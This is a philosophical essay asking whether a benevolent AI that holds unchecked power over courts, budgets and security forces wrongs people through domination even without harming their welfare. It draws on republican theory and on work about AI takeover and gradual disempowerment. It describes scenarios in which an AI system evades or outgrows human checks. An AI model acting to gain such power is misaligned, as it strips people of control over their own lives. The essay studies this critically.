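# Human disempowerment by AI as a wrong of domination, apart from any loss of welfare

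## What does it mean to wrong people without making them worse off?

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), human disempowerment means that humans lose effective power over the decisions that shape their lives and societies. Most writers who worry about it fear its possible consequences, such as poverty, oppression or extinction. A smaller number hold that the loss would wrong people even if nothing bad followed. Some of them draw on the republican tradition in political thought, in which a person is unfree if she lives at another's mercy, however kind the other is. Others draw on the religious idea that humans hold authority over the earth as a trust and may not give it away.

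Both arguments are easiest to examine in a single imagined society where an AI system runs the public budget, the courts and the security forces, and runs them well. Everyone is at least as rich, healthy and safe as before the system started running them. Elections continue on schedule, the winners take office, and the system carries out their decisions. The system has never set aside an election result, but it could set aside any of them, and no parliament, army or other human body could stop it.

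Good results are part of the example, so pointing out that real AI systems make mistakes doesn't answer it. The system also never uses its power, so a citizen who read the newspapers every day of her life would never find a report of it overriding anyone. Does she have anything to complain about?

### A trespass that damages nothing

To harm someone, in the sense used here, is to lower her welfare, meaning how well her life goes for her. To wrong someone is to violate a duty owed to her. Most wrongs are also harms, so ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish the two, but some wrongs leave the person no worse off.

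In February 1994 a Wisconsin company, Steenberg Homes, wanted to cross a field owned by Harvey and Lois Jacque, a retired farming couple, to deliver a mobile home to their neighbour. The only other route was a private road with a sharp curve and up to seven feet of snow. The company asked several times, and the Jacques always refused. When the assistant manager asked how much money it would take, Mr. Jacque said it was not a question of money. The crew cleared a path through the snow and hauled the home across the field anyway. A jury awarded the Jacques $1 in nominal damages, a token sum that recognises a violated right, and $100,000 in punitive damages. A lower court struck out the punitive award because the couple had proved no loss that required compensation. The Wisconsin Supreme Court restored it in *Jacque v. Steenberg Homes, Inc*, reasoning that a right to refuse has no practical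 meaning if a trespasser can ignore it for a token penalty.

The court held that "actual harm" occurs in every intentional trespass, because the owner loses the right to keep others out. This is a wider sense of "harm", which counts the violation itself as a harm. The choice of sense makes no substantive difference as long as the usage is consistent. In the narrower sense used here, the Jacques were wronged but suffered little or no harm.

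They did know about it, though, so someone could count their anger as a loss of welfare. In a case without that complication, a man lets himself into a stranger's house while she is at work, naps in her bed and leaves everything as he found it. She never learns of it. Her property and her peace of mind are intact, but he has plainly wronged her. John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows society to restrain a person only to prevent harm to others. Arthur Ripstein's essay *Beyond the Harm Principle* argues that, read narrowly, this principle misses a familiar class of such wrongs, which most liberals would want to prohibit. Ripstein would replace it with a principle of individual sovereignty, under which each person has a sphere of action where she answers only to herself.

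The napper shows that a wrong needs no loss of welfare, but he is an imperfect parallel to the test case because he entered someone's house, and the AI system has not. A closer parallel is a neighbour who has a copy of someone's house key, never uses it, and cannot be made to return it. Many people would want the key back, but it is much less obvious that the neighbour wrongs them just by having it. The argument about AI rule depends on whether holding such power is a wrong even if it is never used.

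### Power to and power over

"Disempowerment" also needs clarifying, because "power" has more than one meaning. In *AI takeover and human disempowerment*, the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales (2024) distinguishes "power-to," the capacity to undertake a broad range of actions, from "power-over," the ability to get someone else to do what they otherwise would not. Power-over is always held over someone, whereas power-to can grow for everybody at once. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains some power-to from the resulting wealth, and the patients gain some from their better health.

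A person can be under someone else's power without being disempowered. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach, who sets the training and decides who plays where, with the team's consent and for the players' good. Power over people disempowers them when it is illegitimate, and Bales calls this domination. He stays mostly neutral on what makes such power illegitimate, but suggests that it matters whether the holder could use it against the interests of the people under it, or without responding to those interests at all.

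Bales describes two other forms of human disempowerment besides domination. Incapacitation is the loss of people's power to build flourishing lives: to get food and shelter, form friendships and find meaning. Disenfranchisement is the loss of humanity's influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. The test case contains no obvious incapacitation, and its citizens may well have more power-to than their grandparents had. It is less clear whether they are disenfranchised. Their votes still change what happens, but only for as long as the system lets the votes count. Domination fits the case most clearly, because on Bales's definition the ability to control people is enough, even if no one exercises it.

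Bales offers terms for describing the test case but leaves open whether the arrangement is wrong. He thinks it fairly clear that very powerful AI systems would dominate humans in this unexercised sense, then turns to the active kind, where he thinks further work is more useful. He also grants that some readers will deny that unused power disempowers anyone. He mostly leaves aside whether disempowerment is undesirable, remarking that a cruel dictator's loss of control is a different matter from a democracy's.

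A society could reach the test case in more than one way. Bales writes about takeover, in which AI systems actively seize power, and distinguishes it from a slower process in which AI makes the world too complex for humans to understand and steer. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes a slow process of this sort, in which people and institutions hand over one decision after another because the automated system seems more capable or more reliable. Each handover may be reasonable, but together they weaken the institutions through which humans challenge decisions and revise objectives, until humans keep their formal authority but no longer have effective influence. Humans could at that point be numerous and materially prosperous. Ordinary delegation is different because people can take back what they delegate. Sienicki and Sienicki reserve "permanent disempowerment"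 for cases where no realistic means of restoring human influence remains.

The test case is better imagined as the product of drift. A coup would give the citizens an extra grievance, the seizure itself, and that would be a wrong of the napper's kind. Drift leaves only the standing power to object to. (Whether drift can produce domination when no single ruler stands at the end of it is a separate problem.)

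### Three complaints

A citizen of this society might object to the risk that the system could turn bad later, or complain that her welfare is lower because she lacks autonomy. She might also object to the relation of domination itself, on the grounds that she and everyone she knows live under a ruler they cannot check, and that nobody should be in that position however well the ruler behaves.

Domination and loss of welfare tend to occur together. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked that if computers got control, humans would survive at their sufferance and, with luck, might become their pets. In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) gives two reasons not to want to depend on such luck. The first is the risk that it might run out. The second is domination, because anyone who lives only as long as a more powerful party allows it is already a slave. Sparrow also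 mentions losses of welfare: people who know they live at a machine's sufferance may be afraid, will be tempted to pander to it, and will find it harder to make plans.

Changing the case separates the complaints. Suppose engineers prove that the system will never turn on anyone, which removes the complaint about risk. Suppose also that the citizens feel no fear, plan as freely as they ever did and lead lives as self-directed as before, which removes all or nearly all of the complaint about welfare. What remains is the complaint about domination, the only one discussed here. It may not be the most urgent, since anyone facing a real AI system of uncertain character would have good reason to put risk first.

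The political philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks that in a parallel case, that of the ordinary state, people can have an objection that neither lost welfare nor invasion explains. Wilson (2024) sets out the reasoning in *The Pecking Order*, a review of Kolodny's book of that name. People have claims to improvement, which are claims that others better their situation, for instance by providing goods, safety or opportunities. They also have claims against invasion, such as the claim that others not use their bodies. An ideal state would meet every claim to improvement and use force only in ways that count as justified defence, so neither kind of claim would give its subjects grounds to object to it. Yet most people think that even a very good state owes its subjects a justification for ruling them. Kolodny (2022), in *Towards an Analysis of Social Hierarchy*, calls what is left over "a stubborn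 residue" and conjectures that claims against standing as an inferior to another natural individual account for it.

An argument by elimination is only as strong as the conviction it starts from, and someone who feels no unease about the ideal state can reply that there is no residue to explain. Wilson reports Kolodny's answer that this person would also have to give up many other ordinary convictions about politics, including those about discrimination and equal liberty, because they turn out to need the same claims. That is a serious consideration, though not a proof. The argument also does not settle the test case, for two reasons. Kolodny thinks the residue concerns inferiority, and disputes the republican view that it concerns others' capacity to interfere. And an AI system is not a natural individual, so even a reader whom he convinces about states may doubt that a machine can be the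 superior party.

### What the test case holds fixed

The citizens of the test case are as rich, healthy and safe as before, but whether their lives go as well depends on what makes a life go well, which philosophers disagree about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sorts the main theories into three groups. Hedonists hold that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the fulfilment of a person's desires. Objective list theorists hold that it includes goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that are valuable for more than the pleasure or satisfied desire they bring.

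If hedonism is true and the citizens enjoy their lives as much as ever, they are no worse off, so any complaint they have must be about something other than welfare. Not everyone will accept this conclusion. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person whatever experiences she most valued for the rest of her life, without her knowing that they were unreal. People who would refuse to plug in tend to think that welfare involves more than how life feels from the inside, and they may suspect that the citizens in the test case have also lost some welfare without feeling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against dismissing hedonism after only a quick look at Nozick's example.

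Desire theories also allow people to be wronged without being made worse off, but only if they don't care about governing themselves. A woman who wants a long, comfortable life among her friends, and does not care who runs the courts, loses nothing in the test case. Her neighbour wants to belong to a people that governs itself. If her people no longer does, her desire is unfulfilled whether or not she notices, just as someone on Nozick's experience machine who wanted to write a great novel has not written one. Some desire theorists give extra weight to desires about the shape of one's whole life, and on their view the neighbour's loss could be large. How many citizens are worse off therefore depends on what they want, whereas the complaint about domination is supposed to hold equally for both women.

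Wronging people is harder to distinguish from making them worse off if welfare is an objective list that includes autonomy. Reichlin (2025), in *The Desirability of the Good*, defends a list of six goods: friendship and other affective relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, health, and autonomy or freedom. Part of his evidence for including freedom is the depressive effect of losing it when a democracy fails. People who have always been free to speak, travel and decide for themselves seldom rejoice in it, but that effect shows how much these liberties had contributed to their welfare. If freedom is a component of welfare, a ruler who takes it away harms people by doing so, and the complaint about domination starts to look like a complaint about lost welfare.

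It is unclear whether the test case triggers this. Autonomy, as Reichlin describes it, is the capacity to make decisions for oneself and to direct one's life by one's own values and projects. The citizens still do that when they speak, travel and vote, and they may feel no loss. But they have no means of keeping those liberties if the system decides otherwise, and they are worse off in autonomy only if autonomy includes that kind of security. Reichlin also allows that autonomy may be worth less to some people, such as those who suffer from uncertainty when making decisions. Wrongs do not lessen in the same way, since the napper wrongs a timid householder as much as a confident one.

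Welfarists hold that well-being is, ultimately, all that matters morally. A welfarist who is also a hedonist must find nothing wrong with the test case. One who counts autonomy as part of well-being can object to it, but only as a loss that enough health and comfort might outweigh. People who call AI rule a wrong usually mean something that health and comfort could not outweigh so easily.

For these reasons the test case holds fixed only material welfare, meaning income, health, safety and comfort, which can stay constant on any theory of the good life. A defender of the domination complaint can then argue that people could have all the material goods they need and still have a grievance, without first settling what welfare is. A reader who counts autonomy as part of living well may add that the citizens have also been harmed, but she would need a further argument to show that the wrong consists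 only of that harm.

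## Why does a kind master still take away freedom?

Republican philosophers explain what is wrong with unused power by starting from slavery in ancient Rome. The Romans called a slave's owner a *dominus*, or master, and their relationship *dominatio*. They contrasted the slave with the *liber*, or free person, whom the law protected in choosing as she wished in a standard range of matters, whatever anyone else wanted her to do.

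A slave may have a generous master who lets her arrange her own day, keep what she earns and say what she thinks, and who has never punished her. She may well live better than a free labourer. But she has these liberties only with his permission, which he could withdraw at any time, and for that reason the Romans still counted her as unfree.

The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit told the magazine Persuasion that, for the Romans, being free meant not having a boss. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner have done the most to revive this idea, which philosophers now call freedom as non-domination. Its main rival is freedom as non-interference, which implies that the generous master's slave is free as long as he leaves her alone.

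### The doorkeeper

Isaiah Berlin, the best-known defender of freedom as non-interference, compared the options in a choice to doors. A person is free to the extent that other people leave the doors open, including the doors she doesn't want to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit traces to Thomas Hobbes the simpler view that people are unfree only when something stops them from doing what they want. On that view, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison, which is why Berlin included the unwanted doors.

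Pettit agrees about the doors but adds a doorkeeper, who can shut any of them whenever he likes. Even if he never does, a person walks through only because he lets her. Pettit's argument for counting this as a loss of freedom parallels Berlin's argument that a prisoner cannot free himself by changing his own wishes. If non-interference were enough for freedom, a slave could free herself by flattering her master until he left her alone, which would be just as odd. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) quotes Pettit's denial that anyone becomes free by "cozying up to the powerful".

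Simpson also reports a reply from critics such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who suggest measuring freedom by how much interference a person can expect over time. On this measure, the flattering slave is still unfree because her master's mood may change, and there is no need to treat unused power as a loss in itself. The two theories fully diverge only if the master is certain never to interfere. Carter and Kramer can then say that the slave's freedom lacks nothing, while Pettit holds that she still has a master. Simpson fears that the disagreement in this case is only about words, with one side stressing that the master could interfere and the other that he won't.

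The example of the kind master cannot show by itself that domination takes away freedom, because so much else is wrong with slavery. Pettit concedes this in a 2026 draft, quoting Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". MacRae, in *Does domination require unequal power?*, lists inferior status, subjugation and the pressure to ingratiate oneself among the features that the kind master case shares with those of the benevolent despot and the decent husband in a patriarchal society. Someone who recoils from the kind master could be reacting to any of these. The example does show that a slave has a serious complaint even if the master never interferes. Showing that the complaint is about *freedom* requires the further argument from flattery.

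Pettit also has a historical explanation of why non-interference came to seem the obvious view of freedom. Hobbes used it to defend absolute government. Later writers used it to defend British rule over the American colonies, reasoning that if every law interferes with people, then every law reduces their freedom, and no government is especially hostile to liberty. Jeremy Bentham and William Paley adopted it because they wanted to include everyone, whereas earlier republicans had reserved citizenship for propertied men. Making women and servants independent of their masters would have overturned most households, but if freedom meant only the absence of interference, they could already count as free.

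### Three conditions

In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit held that one party dominates another to the extent that it has the capacity to interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in some of the other's choices. In *Sommario per punti* (2000), a summary written for the Italian edition, he describes interference as worsening someone's choice more or less intentionally. In the draft *Domination and Subordination* (2026), where he answers Kolodny, he specifies that to interfere is to remove an option, replace it, misrepresent it, or credibly threaten to do one of these things.

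Suppose an employee is deciding whether to speak for the government at election time, speak against it or keep quiet. Her employer could interfere by removing an option, such as by locking her out of the meeting. He could replace an option by attaching a penalty, so that speaking against the government also means losing her job. Or he could misrepresent an option by lying to her about what the law allows. A bonus for keeping quiet would not be interference, since she could turn it down and still have every option she started with. If he can fire her at will, he has the *capacity* to interfere even if he does none of this, and when she speaks her mind, she does so because he puts up with it.

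The definition also refers to *some* of a person's choices, and it matters which ones. A stranger who takes the last seat in a café removes an option from the next customer, but he is not her master. Pettit's draft therefore distinguishes the domination of a choice, which may always be somewhat bad, from the domination of a person, which is clearly objectionable. A person is dominated when someone has this power over her basic liberties, the choices that matter for flourishing in her society. These include saying what she thinks, associating with others, moving house, changing jobs and owning property.

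Basic liberties have to be choices that everyone can make and enjoy at the same time. Nobody can have the liberty to drive on whichever side of the road they like, and the liberty to address an assembly would be worthless if everyone used it at once. Rules of the road and rules of debate turn these into liberties that everyone can share. The list of basic liberties changes with technology and custom, so a Roman citizen's would look strange today. Some republicans doubt that the focus on persons adds much. *The freedom of choice and persons in republican theory* (2025) argues that, except for rhetorical purposes, it is usually better to talk about free choices.

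The remaining condition, that the power be *arbitrary*, has caused the most trouble, and Pettit has changed how he states it.

### From "arbitrary" to "uncontrolled"

In 1997 Pettit defined interference as arbitrary to the extent that nothing forced the person interfering to heed the interests and ideas of those affected. By 2012, in *On the People's Terms*, he preferred to say that a power dominates when the people subject to it do not control it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) explains the change partly as a way to avoid misunderstanding, since "arbitrary" suggests power used without good reason and "interests" suggests that we must first work out what is good for people. Pettit wanted a definition that someone could apply without a theory of what is right or good.

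His recent draft makes the same point by distinguishing an "arbitrary power of interference", which is an unchecked power, from a "power of arbitrary interference", which critics tend to hear as a power to interfere wrongly. A ruler with unchecked power is a master even if his every act is justified.

Power might stop being arbitrary once something forces it to serve people's interests, or only once those people control it themselves. A generous slave owner's power is arbitrary under either definition, because nothing forces him to be generous. The definitions can disagree about a ruler who is forced to govern well. Suppose an honest court overseas will dismiss a colonial governor if he neglects the inhabitants' interests, but the inhabitants have no say over the governor or the court. He may not dominate them under the first definition, but he does under the second, however well the court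 does its job.

Pettit's 1997 theory supports the governor less than this suggests, because it required rulers to heed people's ideas as well as their interests, and it measured those interests by what people avow or would readily avow. A court that consulted nobody would probably fail that test. The governor's best defence is a version that defines interests as whatever is actually good for the public. Samuel Arnold and John Harris defend something close to this, and consider it Pettit's earliest and best view. The republican theorist Frank Lovett objects that if rulers dominate only when they fail to serve the common good, calling them dominators may add little to saying that they govern badly. A defender could answer that the common good needs robust protection as well as a correct description, but a court can provide that protection without giving the inhabitants any control.

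Lovett's earlier view gives a benevolent ruler another way to avoid dominating people. He held that power is not arbitrary if effective rules, known to everyone, reliably constrain it. On this view, if a ruling group agrees to have its privileges written down and enforced by independent judges, its domination shrinks, even though the other groups had no part in writing the rules. Lovett accepted that a regime like Jim Crow, the system of racial segregation in the American South, might stop dominating people if it followed its own rules strictly enough, though it would still be oppressive. That is hard to believe when one race wrote the rules for another, which is a good reason to prefer Pettit's appeal to control.

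Simpson retells an example from Pettit to show what control means. A woman who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to her drinks cabinet and makes him promise to return it only at a day's notice. If he refuses to return it that evening, he interferes with her but does not dominate her, because she set the terms. If he kept it longer because he thought that would do her good, he would dominate her. Pettit says that freedom requires independence of other people's will, "even the goodwill of others". A person's conscience is not enough of a check either, because that person can act against it. Pettit allows an exception for inner obstacles that really disable a person, such as a phobia.

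### Looking others in the eye

No law can protect people against every possible interference, so republicans need to say how much protection is enough. Pettit proposes the eyeball test, under which people have enough protection when they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, or at least without any reason that comes from another's power to interfere. The test allows a good deal of inequality. One citizen may own a private plane while another takes the bus, as long as she cannot use her wealth to bully the other.

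The test is whether people have reason to be afraid, which may not match how they feel. A defiant slave may stare his master down and still have every reason to fear him. Fear may also be unfounded, as when a timid citizen with secure rights is afraid of her boss although he has no power that would justify it.

Below that threshold, domination comes in degrees. It is more intense when interference would be easier or more serious, and more extensive when it reaches more of a person's choices. A landlord who can evict a tenant with a phone call dominates her more than one who must first win a court case. In his handbook chapter, Pettit adds that power may be lasting or may depend on a lucky opportunity, as a mugger's does, and that an agent's ability to interfere can vary with how congenial the agent finds interfering.

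Pettit's last point is hard to reconcile with his view that a master's goodwill is no protection against domination. If finding cruelty repugnant makes a master less able to be cruel, then a kind master dominates less than a brutal one. Lovett explicitly denies that self-restraint by the powerful reduces domination at all. Pettit could reconcile his two statements by counting only repugnance so strong that it makes a master unable to be cruel. An ordinary kind master, who could still use the whip if he were angry enough, would then dominate no less because of his kindness.

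Someone can also be dominated without knowing it. In 1997 Pettit thought that domination would tend to be common knowledge, with everyone aware of it and aware that others were aware, except mainly in cases of covert manipulation. In his 2026 draft, he stresses that this awareness is likely but never necessary. Suppose a tenant discovers, years after moving out, that her landlord could have evicted her at any time without giving a reason. She was untroubled while she lived there, but she can now see that she was badly placed throughout. Kolodny's subordination, by contrast, exists only where the people involved register the difference in power. Pettit illustrates the contrast with Torvald and Nora, the married couple in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*. On his reading of Kolodny, Torvald could end Nora's subordination by being entirely goodwilled towards her, perhaps regretting the powers the law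 gives him, but her domination would last until the law changed.

Pettit holds that the dominator, unlike the victim, must know that he has the means to interfere, because without that knowledge he is not strictly able to interfere. By this reasoning, a neighbour who has forgotten that he has someone's house key has no power over her until he finds it. Kolodny replies that ignorance is hardly an external constraint, and that people tend to discover such powers. Pettit grants that they do, but says this only makes future domination likely.

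### Coercion without a master

A state that protects people from one another needs police, courts and prisons, which also give it the means to dominate everyone. Bentham thought that every coercive law takes away some liberty. Republicans think the law can resemble the friend with the key, who interferes with someone on that person's terms. But no citizen sets the state's terms alone, and citizens disagree about what they should be. Pettit's solution is for citizens to share control equally.

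His draft describes the powers that citizens would have to take away from the state. A state that can stop people from leaving has corralling power, which a constitutional right to emigrate removes. A state that can treat similar people differently has discriminatory power, which general laws and independent courts remedy. A state could give up both powers and still impose whatever uniform laws it liked. To limit this discretion, citizens need elections and the ability to challenge decisions in the courts, in the media and on the streets.

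Even then, many people will dislike many laws. Pettit offers them the tough-luck test, a counterpart of the eyeball test. Suppose the government decides to build a prison next to a woman's home. If citizens share control equally enough, she has good reason to think the decision was just tough luck and not necessarily the work of officials hostile or indifferent to people like her. The system can pass the test even if one official did dislike her, provided it would have reached the same decision without him.

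Simpson doubts that an equal share of control is control at all. One vote among millions decides nothing, even if all the votes are equal. In his example, a gang attacks one of its own members, who may have had as much influence over the gang as anyone else but plainly does not control what it is doing to him. The tough-luck test can explain why the gang dominates him, since its hostility to him is the whole reason for the attack. But then the citizen next to the new prison is protected mainly by the system's fair treatment of her, rather than by her tiny share of control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an appeal to a fair share brings back the kind of moral notion Pettit was trying to keep out of the definition. Citizens can reasonably demand an equal share, but it gives them much less control than the drinker has over her friend.

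### Can anyone escape?

Paley complained in 1785 that republicans were asking for too much. A review of Eric MacGilvray's *Liberal Freedom* quotes Paley's advice to reject definitions that make civil freedom depend on something "unattainable in experience". Simpson and Kolodny have turned this complaint into an argument that republican freedom is impossible. They say that if someone's mere ability to interfere with a person takes away her freedom, then everybody is unfree, because other people could always band together against anyone.

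Simpson builds up to this with the example of a slave who has three masters. No master can overpower the slave alone, but any two can together. In the first version, one master wants to attack and the other two are too kind to join in. The slave is clearly at the mercy of those two, since either could change her mind and join in. In the second version, all three are kind. Only the first master's intentions have changed, and republicans hold that good intentions do not make anyone free. The slave would still be wise to keep his masters happy, and Simpson concludes that they still dominate him.

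He then replaces the slave with a young Dalit, a member of the castes once called untouchable, who is drawing water from a village well that upper castes also use. Within living memory, villagers lynched Dalits for this. The young man could fight off one attacker but not several. Suppose that everyone in the village has sincerely given up caste prejudice, and he draws his water without thinking of danger. Only the villagers' convictions stop them from attacking him together, so by Pettit's standard he is as unfree as before. The same is true of anyone who lives among other people, including kings and generals.

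Pettit's first defence distinguishes two kinds of possibility. Sometimes it is possible *for* an agent to interfere with someone, because the agent exists, has the power and needs only to decide. A slave owner is such an agent. At other times it is only possible *that* such an agent might come to exist, as when a group of strangers might one day meet, discover a shared hatred of someone and organise against her. She has reason to worry about those strangers in proportion to how likely they are to organise. The slave has that kind of worry too, but he also has a complaint that does not depend on likelihood, because he is already in someone's power. The owner's power actually exists, so objecting to it does not require caring about what happens in imaginary worlds, as Kolodny suggests when he calls republicans "possibilists".

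Simpson anticipates this reply and thinks it is not open to Pettit. Pettit says that citizens keep the state in check because they could resist it together, if necessary by revolution. Those citizens are not an organised agent, so he has to accept that a loose collection of people can have a power that none of its members has. But if loose collections have such powers, each person's neighbours dominate her, and if they do not, nobody controls the state and it dominates everyone. To argue that loose collections do have such powers, Simpson describes holidaymakers who see a swimmer in trouble and could form a human chain to reach him. If one of them shouts "Can we save him?", it would be wrong to answer "No" just because the chain has not formed yet.

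Lovett and Pettit reply to Simpson in *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), and both have developed the reply since. They hold that people can act together only if each has reason to expect the others to play their part. In one of Pettit's examples, someone walks into a café full of hostile racists, each of whom knows that the rest would back him if he told the newcomer to get out. The customers dominate the newcomer even if they all leave him alone. Students in a lecture hall don't dominate their professor in this way. They could chase her out if they all tried, but a student who charged the lectern would have no reason to think that anyone would follow. Lovett calls a group like the café customers a latent team, one that has already solved its coordination problem or is about to.

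Pettit treats citizens as a team with a limited set of plans. They know how to vote a government out, take it to court or protest in the streets, and each can expect others to join in. They have no such plan for persecuting a single neighbour. Pettit compares them to drivers, who jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road but have no way of jointly attacking cyclists. Kolodny objects that citizens who can restrain the state could also stop restraining it and let it attack someone. Pettit answers that citizens can have a plan for restraining the state without having one for ceasing to restrain it, just as drivers have no joint plan for abandoning the rules of the road.

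The reply succeeds against the claim that domination is inescapable. It also handles Simpson's beach example, since the holidaymakers are a latent team because people who see someone drowning can usually count on one another to help. Its account of the village is believable too, because a man who attacked the Dalit could expect his neighbours to join him before the change of heart but not after.

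But this makes the young man's freedom depend on what his neighbours have come to believe. Pettit would want to describe the others' decency as an external obstacle to each would-be attacker, and it is one, but nothing external restrains the villagers as a whole. Simpson's conclusion that freedom depends on civic virtue is therefore at least partly right. Pettit's claim about the citizenry is also less secure than his claim about the lecture hall, because a majority that shares a prejudice has a ready plan for acting on it, which is to vote. Entrenched rights can block that plan only while enough people uphold them. Pettit accepts that citizens might remake their constitution by irregular means, as the Americans did in 1787, and says only that this makes persecution a possibility to worry about when it is probable. He offers his sketch of popular control to show that the idea is coherent,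 not that it is feasible, so a minority in an actual democracy may still be dominated.

Republicans could also avoid Simpson's argument by saying that domination requires unequal power. Andreas Schmidt describes a lawless Wild West town in which everyone is a perfect shot and could kill anyone else with impunity. Schmidt thinks the inhabitants dominate one another, but MacRae argues that they do not, since none of them is anyone's master or inferior. If MacRae is right, then people who are all equally vulnerable to being ganged up on do not dominate one another either. But a republican who says this has moved some way towards Kolodny's view that the real complaint is about inferiority. Lovett, persuaded by Schmidt, no longer thinks domination requires unequal power.

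Simpson also concludes that people with enough inner restraint do not threaten anyone's freedom. If so, a sufficiently virtuous master would leave his slave free, and Simpson is inclined to describe what is still wrong between them as subordination. But this does not follow from the argument about coalitions. A person living in society relies on the decency of many others, who would have to find one another and agree before they could do her much harm, whereas the slave relies on one man, who could harm him simply by changing his mind.

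## Would a friendly superintelligence be our master?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks all of humanity would be in the position of the kind master's slave if someone built a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every domain. He starts from Marvin Minsky's remark that humans would be lucky if such machines kept them as pets.

Most people who take this future seriously work on what Sparrow calls the Friendly AI problem, which is how to make sure that powerful machines keep caring about human interests. A few welcome that future. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, quotes the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, who said in 2015 that people want to be "the family pet". Sparrow objects that solving the Friendly AI problem would only give humans a better owner.

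### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and conclusions, Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligence would be able to interfere in human choices.
2. It could defeat any human attempt to limit or remove that ability.
3. An agent dominates people if it can interfere in their choices and they have no effective check on it, whatever the agent wants.
4. So a superintelligence would dominate humans, however friendly it was.
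5. Anyone living under domination is unfree.
6. So humans living with a friendly superintelligence would be unfree.
7. People have strong reason not to create something that would make them all unfree.
8. So if AI research might produce a superintelligence, there is strong reason to halt it.

Friendliness makes no difference to the argument because it concerns what the machine wants, which is irrelevant under premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 are predictions that Sparrow takes from writers he is criticising, such as Nick Bostrom (*Superintelligence*). These writers can hardly reject the predictions, because they worry about whether the machine will be friendly on the grounds that probably no one could restrain it. A reader who thinks humans could keep control of a superintelligence can reject premise 2, and the argument then gives her no reason to fear domination.

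*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost 2026) explains why premise 2 might hold even if humans kept a legal veto. When a human institution dominates people, republicans prescribe reforms, such as narrowing its mandate or replacing its officials. Legislators occasionally change a central bank's mandate, for example. But if the domination comes from the gap in capability between humans and the AI, reforming the institution does not close that gap, and a right to overrule the AI is of little use to people who cannot exercise it in practice.

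Comparing the citizens to pets makes the argument vivid, but the slave of a kind master is a closer parallel. Owners constantly interfere with their pets, deciding what a dog eats, when it goes out and whether it has puppies. The AI in the test case does nothing like this to the citizens, so someone who hates the thought of being a pet may be reacting to interference, which the argument doesn't need, rather than to unused power. Pets are also better placed than the citizens in one respect, because laws against cruelty restrain their owners.

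*The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) also uses human treatment of animals as a model, but it does so to propose judging a superintelligence by how it chooses to treat less capable agents. Doing well on this test would be some evidence that a machine is friendly. Sparrow would answer that the machine could still be our master, just as an owner who treats animals very well still owns them.

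### Good intentions and consultation

Sparrow argues that a dictator who interferes only for people's good is still a dictator. A friendly AI that interfered only in people's interests would likewise have arbitrary power on Pettit's early definition, which Sparrow uses, because it would heed those interests only as long as it wanted to. If it can operate on a patient over her refusal, the decision isn't hers, even if it knows better than she does whether she needs the operation.

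A better reply is that the AI could first ask people to decide what they want, then work out how to achieve it, much as a civil service carries out a parliament's decisions. Sparrow grants that this reply has some merit and that AI can be a useful tool. But he thinks that power is compatible with freedom only when it is "hostage to reason". In his view, a government must listen to its citizens and must also lose its power if it fails to convince them, with overthrow as their last resort.

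The test case already includes the consultation, through elections. But the system could stop honouring the results at any time, so citizens have an effective vote only with its permission, just as a kind master's slave has evenings off only with his master's permission.

Citizens have little hope of overthrowing a modern state with a loyal army, so overthrow may seem too demanding a standard. They still have milder checks on a human government, because it depends on soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate long before there is a revolution. A system that runs the courts and the security forces by itself needs much less cooperation, so citizens lose these checks as well as the power to overthrow their ruler.

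### "Would not" and "could not"

Some people who work on the Friendly AI problem want a guarantee that a superintelligence will never turn on humanity. Outside restraints would be unlikely to hold it, so the guarantee depends on the machine wanting to serve human interests from the start and never wanting to change its motives.

Sparrow admits that this case pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that the guarantee covers only what the machine *would* do. The machine could still destroy humanity if it wanted to. Human freedom requires a machine that *could not* act against humanity's interests, presumably because its design prevented it from ever wanting to.

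The problem with this answer is that a machine whose design rules out hostile desires would still run the security forces, so it could still turn on people if it wanted to. If that is enough for domination, ruling out the desire does not preserve freedom, and Sparrow should not suggest that it would. If ruling out the desire does preserve freedom, he needs another reason to think that a machine with merely steady good intentions dominates anyone.

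Pettit's theory gives some support both to the view that a fixed benevolent character limits the machine's power and to the view that it is only a fact about the machine's will. His exceptions for disabling phobias and for agents who don't know what means they have show that a limit on power can lie inside the agent. But someone with a disabling phobia of blood would fail if he decided to stab his neighbour, whereas the machine would succeed if it decided to attack. Its character only ensures that it never will decide to. In this respect its benevolence is more like a conviction than a phobia, and slaves are still unfree when their master's convictions keep him from harming them.

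Sparrow could answer this difficulty with Pettit's distinction between two kinds of possibility. If a machine leaves people alone because it judges that it should, interference is possible *for* it, since it need only judge differently. If its design rules out hostile desires in every situation, it is possible only *that* someone will alter the design and so create a dominating agent. People should worry about that alteration in proportion to how likely it is. They should also worry about anyone already able to make it, since that person would have enormous power over everyone else. But Pettit also describes domination as exposure to an agent who could interfere if it wanted to, and people remain exposed in this way to the machine with the fixed design, so his theory does not clearly settle the case.

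With software, "would not" can also be hard to tell apart from "could not". If the engineers' imagined proof that the system will never turn on anyone covers only the situations the system will actually meet, it shows that the system won't interfere. But if the proof covers every situation the system could meet, including clever attempts to persuade it and opportunities to rewrite itself, it shows something much closer to inability.

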